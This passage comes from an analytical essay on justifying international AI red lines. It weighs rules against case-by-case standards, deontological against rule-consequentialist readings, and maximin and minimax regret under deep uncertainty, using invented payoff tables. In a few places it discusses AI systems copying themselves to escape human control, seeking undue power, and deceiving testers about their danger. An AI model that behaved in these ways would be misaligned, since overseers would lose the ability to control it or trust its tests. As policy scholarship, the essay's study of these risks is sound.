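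The 4% figure depends heavily on the other numbers. If each harmless system were worth 100 instead of 10, the ban would do better only if the reviewers missed more than 40% of the dangerous ones. If each dangerous system would cause a loss of 10,000, the ban would do better at any miss rate above 0.4%. Kaplow's costs also change the result. If reviewing a system costs 0.5 more than checking it against the ban, the reviews cost an extra 50 in total and the break-even point falls to 3%. The assumption most generous to the ban is that it catches all five dangerous systems. The free-to-download system above got past a ban because its q was low. If the ban misses some dangerous systems too, it does better only when the reviewers' miss rate is more than four percentage points higher than its own.

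Posner's objection to Kaplow's model applies here too. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature needs estimates of things such as the harm, the number of accidents and the cost of enforcement. If it has them all, it may already know enough to decide what the law should permit, and choosing a legal form has saved it no work. If it doesn't, it has to decide how much research to do before choosing, then how much research to put into that decision, and so on without end. A drafter who says "nobody can estimate r, so we need a ban" has a version of this problem, because q* already includes an estimate of r·L.

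The objection is weaker against the error-cost argument. The drafter needs to know only whether the reviewers' miss rate, m, is above or below 4%, and she can estimate that without learning much about any particular model. For instance, she could give the reviewers systems she already knows to be dangerous and count how many they catch. But they would have to catch 74 in a row for her to be 95% confident that m is below 4%. She would probably have trouble finding that many dangerous systems, so for now both sides can only guess at m.

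Schauer did not think that rules are always the better choice. He had some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials get things wrong, and he thought the answer depended on the officials, the institution, the country and the period. But his argument does show that a single case where breaking a rule would be better is weak evidence against the rule. The ban may well be wrong for the system in the vetted laboratories, but it could still be the better policy across all 100 systems.

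### Who may act on new evidence

Rules also allocate power among decision-makers, and *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) defends them on that ground. Schauer's shorter article gives the example of a US law against electronic surveillance without a court order, which has exceptions for emergencies involving national security or organised crime. He is reluctant to let a police officer add another exception, even if the officer concludes, perhaps correctly, that bugging a suspect would do more good than harm. An AI developer that argues r is tiny for its own model is in much the same position as the officer, and it also makes money if regulators believe it.

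If the developer went ahead anyway, punishing it would be awkward. Schauer points out that people find it hard to punish someone whose violation turned out well. When r is 0.0005, 1,999 out of 2,000 capable systems cause no harm, so nearly every violator could point to a good result. Schauer suggests instead punishing only the violations that turn out badly, but so severely that nobody breaks the rule without being nearly certain of a good result. That would work poorly for catastrophic AI risks, since a company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns.

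The two kinds of rule also call for different responses to new evidence. Under weighted precaution, every new estimate of q, r, L or B counts immediately. The system is permitted in the vetted laboratories as long as r stays below 10/(0.9 × 10,000), or about 0.0011, so an estimate a little more than twice the current one would reverse the decision. Harm depends on attackers and their targets as well as on the model, as Jackson and colleagues stress, so r can double because a criminal group gets better organised, even if the system doesn't change. Updating the decision this way is sensible if the estimates are good. If they aren't, companies face decisions that keep changing, and anyone who wants a different decision needs to shift the estimate of r by only a little more than a factor of two.

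Under the ban, new evidence about q can change whether a particular system is prohibited, but evidence about r, L or B can't. Evidence about those three should go to the people who wrote the ban, as a reason to move q* or repeal the ban. Schauer draws this distinction between applying a rule and revising it. For example, the US Constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators, apparently to ensure maturity. Congress might find good evidence that 35 would now serve that purpose better, but it can't turn away a 32-year-old without a constitutional amendment.

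The ban above, with q* at 0.1, fits an r of 0.01. If good evidence brought r down to 0.002 for the whole class of systems, r·L would fall from 100 to 20 and q* should rise to 0.5. Systems that very probably have the capability would remain illegal. If r fell below 0.001, the expected loss would be smaller than the benefit even for a system that certainly has the capability, and weighing would no longer support any ban. If r instead rose to 0.1, q* should fall to 0.01, and a government that refused to lower it would leave people exposed to systems that should be banned under weighing.

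One low estimate should not be enough to reopen a ban, because distrust of such estimates was a main reason for having it. Refusing to reopen it becomes indefensible, at least for someone who supports the ban because of its consequences, once independent researchers' estimates of r for the whole class, including the pessimistic ones, are below 0.001. By then, the argument that reviewers' mistakes would do too much harm also fails, because a capable system they missed would still be expected to do more good than harm. A treaty could allow for this by having the parties review r for the whole class every few years. Between reviews, no developer could use r to argue for its own model.

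### Lines that rivals can agree on

Bans may also make it easier for governments to agree on whether one of them has broken a treaty, however well they estimate r. Suppose two rival governments sign a treaty based on weighted precaution, then assess the same system and both put q at 0.9. One puts r at 0.0005, gets an expected loss of 4.5 and allows the system. The other puts r at 0.01, gets 90 and accuses the first of breaking the treaty. Neither can tell whether the other's estimate is honest. Under a capability ban they would have to agree only on q.

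The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for sharp lines in his work on limited war. Enemies who can barely communicate can both recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit. If the limit is "only a few nuclear weapons", each side will choose the number, size and targets that suit it. A sharp line is also harder to erode by small steps, because a total ban has no permitted amount to raise slightly. If a regulator allows expected losses up to 10, a company at 10.5 will ask for an exception, refusing such a small excess will look petty, and the next company will ask for 11.

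Agreeing on a line does not guarantee that anyone will keep to it. Posner describes drivers who meet on a road without lanes and all do better if they keep to the same side. Once enough of them drive on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. With AI red lines, however, a country might gain by crossing a line while its rivals hold back. This makes them closer to the joint projects Posner also describes, where each member does better by cheating unless the others can notice and stop cooperating in later rounds. A sharp line helps in these cases too, provided that the others can see a breach.

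Schelling's argument applies to some clauses better than others. It fits a ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, since a system either has that authority or doesn't. It doesn't fit a limit of q* = 0.1, because nothing is special about 0.1 and a company at 0.11 can make the same complaint as the company at 10.5. The Beijing weapons line doesn't set a clear boundary either, because it leaves "substantially" undefined. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of "meaningful uplift", which they think identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

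A numerical threshold would make the ban easier to enforce, but developers could aim to stay just under it. The ban permits a freely downloadable system with q at 0.09 and r at 0.1, even though its expected loss is 90, nine times its benefit. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers could game benchmarks. A capability ban gives them a reason to do so, because a developer who brings the measured capability just below the line can release the system without making it any safer.

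## Moral constraint or useful rule: two readings of a red line

Suppose a company correctly concludes that releasing a banned model would, just this once, do more good than harm. Someone who still opposes the release can argue that it would wrong somebody, and that benefits to other people can't make up for the wrong. Or she can argue that everyone does better if companies keep to a fixed rule, even though following it is sometimes a mistake. The two arguments usually support the same ban, but they can lead to different conclusions once a rival has broken it or a disaster makes it harmful to keep.

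### The act that a constraint would forbid

Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the moral argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights and a minimal state. For Nozick, rights are *side-constraints*, moral limits on what one may do that good consequences do not override. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, his reason is that people lead separate lives. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. If officials sacrifice one citizen for others, she suffers and the others benefit. A utilitarian can reply that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it. To answer that, Nozick needs the further premise that harm to one person can be outweighed only by benefits to that same person. Readers who reject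 this premise will need another reason to support red lines.

A side-constraint also differs from a goal of minimizing violations. According to Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a moral theory contains a constraint if it forbids someone from doing the prohibited thing once even to prevent several later cases of it. Under a constraint against releasing dangerous models, a laboratory may not release one to frighten governments into stopping five others.

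Side-constraints limit acts, and having a capability is not an act. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but is kept on a locked computer has done nothing to anyone. Reading the Beijing weapons line as a side-constraint therefore requires naming something a person does.

The constraint might forbid building the model. But developers often can't tell in advance what a training run will teach a model, so it would have to forbid taking a chance of building a dangerous one. Releasing the model looks more like a wrong in Nozick's sense, because it exposes strangers to danger for the benefit of customers and shareholders. Nozick allows people to waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a match, but these strangers never agreed to the danger. Neither did people who live downwind of a chemical plant. Unless the constraint also forbids running the plant, it has to specify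 how much danger is too much.

Failing to check the model is harder to fit into Nozick's account, because his rights are negative. They forbid people to do things to others but don't require anyone to do things for them. A drafter can avoid this problem by forbidding the release of an unchecked model. The developer knows whether it ran the tests, so it can be nearly certain of complying. But a developer that ran the tests, found the danger and released the model anyway would also comply. The drafter therefore has to require that the model pass the tests, and passing only makes the danger less likely.

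Another way out is to forbid only intentional harm, following what philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Under it, a pilot may bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will probably die, but may not aim at the civilians. Developers can be fairly sure that they don't intend mass murder. But this rule would exempt every company whose general-purpose model happens to be good at chemistry, and the weapons line is mainly meant for those companies.

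### What to do about a small chance of violation

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raised the most serious problem for absolute constraints: what to do when one isn't sure whether an act would violate them. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out the options. If the constraint forbids any act that might violate it, it forbids nearly everything, since nobody can be certain that a translation app will never help a poisoner. If it forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it forbids almost nothing. The remaining option is to set a cut-off probability, such as q* = 0.1 in the previous section's ban.

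Suppose a company has two very useful models, each with an 8% chance of being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent (the figures are invented). Each is under the cut-off, so the company may release either one, whether or not it releases the other. But if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the two has the capability is 1 − 0.92 × 0.92, or about 15.4%, which is over the cut-off, so the company may not release both. With ten such models the chance would be 57%.

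Models from one company often share data and training methods, so their chances of having the capability probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, where either both models have it or neither does, the joint chance stays at 0.08 and the contradiction disappears. Models from unrelated companies are closer to independent, and a regulator has to deal with all of them. Huemer gives the example of criminal courts. A court that demanded certainty of guilt would never punish anybody, so courts accept less, and whoever sets them up knows that over many trials they will punish some innocent people. Similarly, a regulator who licensed 200 models, each with 99% confidence that it was below the line, should expect about two of them to be above it.

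One reply from defenders of constraints is to apply the cut-off to a whole series of acts. To keep the combined chance for ten independent models under 0.1, each could have a chance of only about 0.01. Huemer objects that a jury would then need stronger evidence to convict because of what earlier juries had done. This is absurd for a court but seems less absurd for an AI treaty, since governments already share out limited allowances such as fishing quotas. But somebody has to decide which models get the allowance. The obvious choice is the most useful ones, which would bring benefits back into a decision that was supposed to exclude them.

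*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, 2008) keeps the cut-off for single acts but bases the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. If the two risks fall on different people, each person can object only to her own risk of 0.08, and the company may release both models. Huemer answers a version of this view with the example of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kill a million civilians. With a cut-off of 10% per person, the rule forbids the shot and permits the missile.

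An AI release could easily have the same structure. If a model were certain to cause 1,000 deaths among the world's eight billion people, each person's risk would be one in eight million, so nobody could object. If each of two models had a 0.08 chance of killing everyone, each person would face both risks, and their total risk would again be 0.154. Huemer concedes that repeated risks to the same person are rarer in ordinary life than risks spread over different people. But repeated risks are the normal case for the disasters that most worry supporters of AI red lines.

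Tarsney tries to show where the cut-off should be by using a principle called stochastic dominance. It rules out an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In his example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. If he did promise, painting is the best possible result and going to the game is the worst. If he didn't, the game is somewhat better than painting. Painting stochastically dominates the game exactly when the probability that he promised is at least 0.5.

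A cut-off of 0.5 may do for a half-remembered promise. Few people would accept it for a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, and Tarsney admits that it looks far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. He presents it as a minimum that other principles could add to, and he shows that the cut-off can fall a long way when people are also unsure how good their options are in other respects. For pairs of acts, he judges each choice separately, so the company could release both models. It could also sell them together as one product if it could have sold them separately. If the two came only as a bundle, the company would face a single choice with a chance of 0.154 and could not release them. Tarsney accepts that this kind of result is very counterintuitive.

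Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a two-stage rule. The agent first discards any act that does too badly on an expected measure of duty, which accounts for how likely the act is to violate one, and then picks the remaining act with the best expected consequences. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, suggests a similar order for AI policy, first excluding uses that violate minimum rights and then comparing the rest on performance and other criteria. Ahn's paper reports no experiments. Both rules require someone to choose how bad an option must be to be excluded.

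Huemer himself would replace absolute constraints with ones that have a large but finite weight. If violating the weapons line counted as a loss of 1,000, a 0.08 chance of violating it would count as a loss of 80, and the company could release a model worth 100. For two such models, the loss would be 160 and the benefit 200, so the company could release both and the contradiction would not arise. But the company would then be weighing risks against benefits again, with an extra penalty for doing wrong.

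### When enough is at stake

Many philosophers who believe in constraints accept *threshold deontology*, the view that a constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough. Tyler Cook gives the example of a murder that would prevent a million others. Nozick may have been somewhat sympathetic to this view, since Huemer points to a footnote in which Nozick comes close to taking back his absolutism. Saul Smilansky objects that threshold deontology mixes two kinds of moral theory, because it decides by consequences above the threshold. Cook argues that it still counts as deontology.

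Drafters of a red line have to consider how often the stakes would be high enough to override it, though they needn't settle what to call it. Almost nobody has to choose between committing one murder and allowing a million, so an exception for such cases makes little difference to the ban on murder. But in AI policy, people on both sides claim that millions of lives are at stake. A company could argue that crossing the line would cure cancer, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise cross it first. If the constraint gave way whenever someone made a plausible claim of that size, companies could escape it fairly often.

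### A rule that works because others accept it

The second justification is *rule consequentialism*, the view that acts should be judged by rules, and rules by the consequences of their general acceptance. Brad Hooker developed a leading version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He asks which set of rules would have the best expected results if about 90% of people accepted them. On this view, a ban on releasing models that help make weapons is justified if its general acceptance would have better expected results than the alternatives, even if a release would violate no one's rights and have no identifiable victim.

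J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, had already accused views like this of "rule worship" in 1956. If the point of a rule is to produce good results, it seems irrational to obey it when breaking it would clearly produce better ones. A related criticism is that the theory collapses into judging each case on its consequences. If the ban would produce better results with an exception for models that only vetted laboratories can use, then the best rule includes that exception. The same applies to each further useful exception, until the rule amounts to "release whatever does more good than harm".

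Hooker replies that the rules must be ones people can learn and will follow. Long lists of exceptions are harder to teach, and people have less reason to rely on promises if they know others may break them whenever that seems best. For AI companies, applying the exceptions honestly is harder than learning them, because each company would judge its own case.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two laboratories each get 10 if both hold back and 4 if both cross the line. If only one crosses, it gets 12 and the other gets 0 (again, the figures are invented). A laboratory that considers only its own results does better by crossing, whatever the other does, so both cross and end up with 4. If the other laboratory holds back, crossing gains only 2, so an expected penalty above 2 removes the incentive to cross. If inspectors catch half of all crossings, the penalty has to be above 4. If the rule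 then gains an exception for crossings that "do more good than harm", and half of the laboratories that inspectors catch can pass off their crossing as an exception, the penalty has to be above 8. Exceptions therefore weaken the deterrent even when each one looks sensible, which is a reason to keep the rule rather than judge case by case.

This answers Smart only in part. If a laboratory were sure that crossing the line would do good and that nobody would ever find out, neither verification nor rivals' trust would give it a reason to hold back. Hooker would still call the crossing wrong, because he defends his theory by its fit with our considered moral convictions, not by a basic duty to do as much good as possible. People who accept that duty will probably still side with Smart, although a laboratory that feels sure on both points may well be mistaken.

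### Which justification the texts support

The Beijing signatories mostly wrote as if red lines were useful rules. In the IDAIS text, they proposed the lines as an "international coordination mechanism", compared them with the cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war, and hoped that good governance would enable AI's "many potential benefits". They did not claim that crossing a line would violate anybody's rights. At Venice, IDAIS participants proposed that states enforce the rules on one another through incentives and penalties, as one would for a rule that has to hold up under competition.

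The FAQ for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the phrase "under any circumstances", which is much closer to a side-constraint. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, likewise describes the campaign as calling for "categorical prohibitions". But the organisers warn that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views, and the signed call refers instead to "shared thresholds" and "universally unacceptable risks". The organisers also appeal to national self-interest and to the wish to let safe innovation continue, neither of which has much to do with rights. Jackson and colleagues trace red lines to both arms control and "the ethics of absolute constraints", and the campaign seems to draw on both.

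The right reading may differ from one red line to the next. One test is to imagine the danger gone and see what reason for the ban remains. If every power station and hospital had perfect computer security, there would be little reason to ban the release of AI agents that attack them. But if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, many opponents would still object that no person had decided to kill its victims. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* ask for "clear human accountability" as well as human control, and a low error rate wouldn't provide that accountability. Similarly, even an accurate social score that caused no unrest would let officials grade a person's whole life and treat her accordingly.

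Objections like these appeal to dignity, the idea that people are never mere material for someone else's purposes. Ahn, drawing on Immanuel Kant, argues that dignity takes precedence over efficiency. The campaign's organisers don't give dignity as their reason for the bans on scoring and autonomous weapons, although they praise the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning for protecting it. Danger matters for these bans too, since a faulty weapon may kill the wrong people.

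The problem of risk is smallest for the bans that rest on dignity. A government knows whether it is scoring its citizens, so the chance of violation is usually close to 0 or 1 and it hardly matters where the cut-off is set. The ban on autonomous weapons is less clear-cut, but a developer testing whether its model can design a pathogen faces much more uncertainty. An absolute constraint is therefore most workable for a few uses of AI and least workable for the capabilities that make up most of the Beijing list.

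### When a rival crosses, a safeguard appears or a disaster looms

Suppose a rival state has already let machines decide whom to kill. If the ban is a side-constraint, this gives nobody else permission to do the same. Other states may still impose sanctions, jam the machines or build defences that keep a person in charge. If the ban is a useful rule, whether to follow the rival depends on what that would achieve. In the example of the two laboratories, one that holds back while its rival crosses the line gets 0, and would get 4 if it crossed too. Each would get 10 if both held back again, so it makes sense to try penalties first. The example also assumes that a second crossing helps whoever makes it, but if a rival had published a model that helps novices make a pathogen, publishing another would protect nobody.

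Suppose engineers invent a filter that reliably stops a model from helping with nerve agents. If the red line is a moral constraint against exposing strangers to more than a set chance of harm, a developer could use the filter to get below that limit and release the model without anyone changing the rule. A filter wouldn't help the state with the autonomous weapons, because the objection there was not only about errors. If the red line is a useful rule, the filter is a good reason for the parties to rewrite the ban. Until they do, the developer should hold back even if the filter works, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise that ends when one party declares itself safe.

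The hardest case is a crossing that would prevent a greater harm. Suppose a natural virus is about to kill ten million people, and a laboratory could use a banned model to look for a treatment. The laboratory has a 30% chance of finding one that would save half of them, an average of 1.5 million lives saved. There is also a 5% chance that a thief will copy the model and use it to kill two million people, an average of 100,000 deaths. These figures are invented, and real ones would be far less certain. An absolute constraint on using the model forbids the attempt, as does a ban that holds "under any circumstances", but a threshold deontologist would probably allow it.

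Hooker's ideal code includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. If laboratories could invoke that exception themselves, the ban would be easy to evade. A treaty could instead let its members vote to lift the ban for one laboratory and one purpose. Someone who regards the ban as a side-constraint can't accept even a unanimous vote, because the protection belongs to the people at risk. On Nozick's view, only those billions of people could waive it.

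## Justifying a ban when the probabilities are unknown

Weighing an AI system's benefits against its harms requires probabilities, and for the worst harms, reliable ones may not exist. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) cites runaway AI as one example of a catastrophe that may have no precedent. Farber calls it *deep uncertainty* when nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence, and warns that leaving such catastrophes out of the analysis could seriously skew it.

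A supporter of red lines can argue that a rule shouldn't depend on probabilities nobody knows. She then needs a way to choose between banning and permitting without them. Decision theorists offer two main rules for this, maximin and minimax regret.

### How much ignorance the argument needs

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a system with a new capability. If the capability proves harmless, permitting the system is worth 10. If it proves catastrophic, permitting it costs 1,000. A ban pays nothing either way. (All the figures in this section's tables are invented.)

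| | Harmless | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | +10 | −1,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

If the government knew the probability of catastrophe, it could weigh the two outcomes, and permission would be better whenever that probability was below 10/1,010, or about 1%. It may not need an exact figure. If experts disagree but their estimates all lie between 2% and 40%, the ban is better throughout the range, and if they all lie between 0.01% and 0.5%, permission is better. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this reasoning *breakeven analysis* and such a range *bounded uncertainty*. The argument from unknown probabilities is needed only when the defensible range includes values above and below 1%.

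One simple response is to treat every possibility as equally likely. In this example, permission then has an expected value of −495, so the ban is clearly better. But the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If an official splits "harmless" into 200 cases, one for each industry that might use the system, the catastrophe becomes one case in 201 and permission has an expected value of about +5. Sunstein rejects the method as arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

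### Two rules that don't use probabilities

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 under permission and 0 under the ban, so the ban is the maximin choice.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances and chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the capability proves harmless, the ban does 10 worse than permission. If it proves catastrophic, permission does 1,000 worse than the ban. The rule therefore chooses the ban again, because its largest regret is 10 and permission's is 1,000.

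The rules can disagree if the benefit is larger. If a harmless system were worth 2,000 instead of 10, maximin would still choose the ban, because it considers only the worst outcomes. Minimax regret would choose permission, because the ban's largest regret would be 2,000 and permission's would still be 1,000. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret for this reason, while Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, as maximin does. Maximin also needs less information, because a regulator only has to rank the outcomes, while minimax regret requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another.

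### When the ban could cause a disaster

Both rules led to the ban partly because the first table listed no bad outcomes for it. But a banned system might turn out to be necessary for defence. For example, a government might ban an AI agent that can break into computer networks, then learn that only such an agent could have found the weaknesses in its power grid before an enemy did.

| | Harmless | Catastrophic | Needed for defence |
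|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +10 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,200 |

The worst outcome of the ban is now −1,200, compared with −1,000 for permission, so maximin favors permission. Minimax regret also favors permission, because the largest regret is 1,200 for the ban and 1,000 for permission. If the −1,200 were −900, both rules would favor the ban again. The result depends on which of two imagined disasters is larger, regardless of how believable either of them is.

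Sunstein made the general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the precautionary principle is incoherent and potentially paralysing because there are risks on all sides. His earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), describes the strong form of the principle as forbidding "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". In the table, a principle that forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe rules out both permission and the ban, which is the remedy it was supposed to require. Maximin avoids this paralysis because it still selects an option.

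Some defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticizes too broad a version of the principle, since most versions apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. That answers the objection in many environmental cases, but not in the case in the table, where both harms are severe. Others would ignore risks that lack enough evidence, but Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the ban's own harms passes the same threshold. Steel also rejects the reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Enacting a regulation is itself an action, so a government can't excuse a ban's harms as omissions.

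Steel's own answer is *proportionality*, which combines two tests. Under *consistency*, the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under *efficiency*, the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test is preferable. Take the principle "if an option could possibly lose 500 or more, forbid it". In the second table, it forbids both permitting the system and banning it, so it can't justify the ban. The principle could be repaired by requiring scientific evidence of the danger instead of a mere possibility. If there is evidence that criminals would misuse the system, but only speculation that anyone would need it for defence, the revised principle consistently recommends the ban.

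Another way is to change the precaution. For example, a government could forbid anyone to release the system but keep one copy in a guarded laboratory for defensive work.

| | Harmless | Catastrophic | Needed for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +10 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,200 |
| Guarded laboratory | +2 | −50 | −100 |

The laboratory never loses as much as 500, so it passes the consistency test. Its worst outcome is a loss of 100 and its largest regret is also 100, so it is also the best option under maximin and minimax regret. The figures assume good security. If thieves could easily copy the system, the laboratory's loss in the catastrophic case would be much closer to 1,000.

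This makes the paralysis objection stronger against some red lines than others. The Global Call's weapons example covers only deployment, so it would allow the laboratory's work, but the Beijing weapons line has no exception for defence.

How bad the ban's own worst case is also matters for treaties. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of error for a proposed treaty against work that materially advances superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while wrongly signing could give up economic, scientific and medical benefits and leave a country militarily behind any state that didn't comply. The decision resembles the first table if falling behind means slower growth, and the second if it could mean conquest by a state with a dangerous system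 of its own.

The zeros in the ban row also depend on everybody obeying. In the first table, suppose a rival will release an equally dangerous system whatever this country does. The ban then loses 1,000 in the catastrophic case, as permission does, and still gives up 10 in the harmless case, so neither rule favours it. A government can therefore use the first table to defend a treaty it expects others to keep, but it has a weaker case for acting alone unless its restraint would influence its rivals.

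### Rawls's conditions, applied to the Beijing lines

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in his theory of justice, thought it plausible when three conditions hold together, not as a general rule. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added the requirement that the threats be realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example, and argues that climate change and genetically modified crops both meet the conditions. Sunstein says the crop example now looks badly out of date.

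Critics say that this makes the principle trivial, because almost everyone would accept a small loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Steel adds that several decision rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. In the first table, for example, maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities all lead to the ban. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that precaution consists of diverse practices, such as those used in navigation, and has no common core.

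The conditions still help identify which red lines are easy to justify. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That would be a strong objection to stopping AI altogether, but each red line gives up only part of what AI can do. The five lines in the IDAIS statement differ greatly in how much they give up.

**Replication and self-improvement.** No one has a reliable probability that an AI system copying itself would permanently escape human control, and the result could be unacceptable if it did. Little would be lost by forbidding copies that nobody approved. A ban on self-improvement could give up more, because systems that help design their successors could speed up research of every kind. That ban meets the small-gains condition only if most of this work can continue with human approval and assistance.

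**Power seeking.** This prohibition sacrifices few benefits, since the word "unduly" already exempts increases in power that people find proper. But the worst outcome varies widely from case to case. A system gaining lasting control of a country's infrastructure would be a catastrophe, while an agent's spare administrator account is usually a problem for the company's security staff. Gardiner's conditions support a ban on the first but don't clearly support one on the second.

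The red line on weapons most clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Few people would miss an AI system's help with designing a nerve agent or a nuclear warhead. Biology is harder, because vaccine research draws on some of the same knowledge, so a broad ban could hinder that research. Regulators may have some evidence about probabilities, since people have tried to build such weapons before. They may therefore be able to bound the probability, and if the whole range were above the break-even point, the ban could be justified without maximin.

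**Cyberattacks.** This line fits the conditions worst. "Serious financial losses" can be bad without being catastrophic, and companies already buy insurance against some of them. The gains from letting defenders use such systems could be large. A line limited to attacks that disable power grids or hospitals across a country would come closer to meeting the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but it would still face the problem shown in the second table.

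**Deception.** Almost nobody benefits from a system that consistently misleads its designers about whether it is dangerous, so banning this gives up very little. The ban also fits the condition about probabilities, because any estimates would rest on tests that the system may have fooled. But deceiving a tester isn't itself a catastrophe. This line exists to protect the other four, so its justification is only as strong as theirs.

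### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin is irrational even as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In his example, someone in New York is choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. If she follows maximin, she must take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Other economists similarly objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose this way.

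Sunstein replies that the complaint assumes the chooser has probabilities. The traveller does, since plane crashes are well recorded and rare. Under deep uncertainty, she would have no small probability to overreact to. Economists such as Milton Friedman deny that anyone is ever in that position, because every choice reveals the probabilities a person is acting on. In the first table, for example, a government that chooses the ban acts as if the chance of catastrophe were at least about 1%. Sunstein answers that his two dogs also reveal probabilities when they avoid cars and strangers, but that this doesn't make those probabilities reliable.

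The reply defends maximin only when nothing is known about the probabilities, and Sunstein thinks such cases are fairly rare in regulation. If regulators know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.05%, Harsanyi's objection applies again. With the first table's figures, permission would be better anywhere in that range, but maximin would still require the ban.

Someone could also defend a ban without claiming that the probabilities are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to not knowing the odds. On this view, a cautious government may give bad outcomes more than their proportionate weight even when it knows how likely they are. For example, if it squared the probability of the harmless outcome before weighing, the break-even chance of catastrophe in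 the first table would fall from about 1% to about 0.5%. This rule is more cautious than ordinary weighing, but unlike maximin, it can still permit a system with a very small risk.

### Options nobody intends to take

Minimax regret also has a problem, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose a ban has a value of 0 whether a system is safe or dangerous, while permission has a value of 10 if the system is safe and −8 if it is dangerous. The ban's largest regret is 10 and permission's is 8, so permission is the minimax-regret choice.

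Now an official adds an emergency programme that gains 5 if the system is dangerous and loses 20 if the system is safe, because the programme was then unnecessary.

| | Safe | Dangerous | Largest regret without the programme | Largest regret with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Permit | +10 | −8 | 8 | 13 |
| Emergency programme | −20 | +5 | – | 30 |

The rule rejects the programme because it has by far the largest regret. But adding the programme raises the best possible result in the dangerous case from 0 to 5, which raises permission's regret there from 8 to 13, so the rule now chooses the ban. Maximin chooses the ban with or without the programme.

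This breaks a condition that Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls contraction consistency. An option that is acceptable on a longer menu should stay acceptable when other options are removed. Here the ban is acceptable with the emergency programme on the menu and unacceptable without it. A defender of minimax regret can say that the programme shows how much better the government could have done, which is a reasonable thing to regret. But whoever writes the menu gains influence over the decision. An official who wants a ban could add an expensive programme she doesn't intend to fund, and one who wants permission could remove it. Governments that used this rule in a treaty would also have to agree on the list of alternatives.

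Stewart also shows that one precise principle of precaution contradicts ordinary judgement, even if people can't compare the likelihood or value of every outcome. The principle rejects whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and rules out neither if the chances are equal. Suppose two release plans have the same chance of catastrophe, but one gives patients a better chance of a useful treatment. The principle won't rule out the worse plan, though people would naturally choose the better one. A defender could drop the clause about equal chances and use benefits to choose between such options, but Stewart proves a similar result for a version without that clause.

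### Which catastrophes count

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the decision depends on who can imagine the largest loss. An opponent of a ban can imagine a disaster that only the banned system would have prevented, such as an asteroid that no other system would have spotted in time, and a supporter can then imagine a worse disaster that only the system would cause. Maximin therefore needs some test for which outcomes may be counted.

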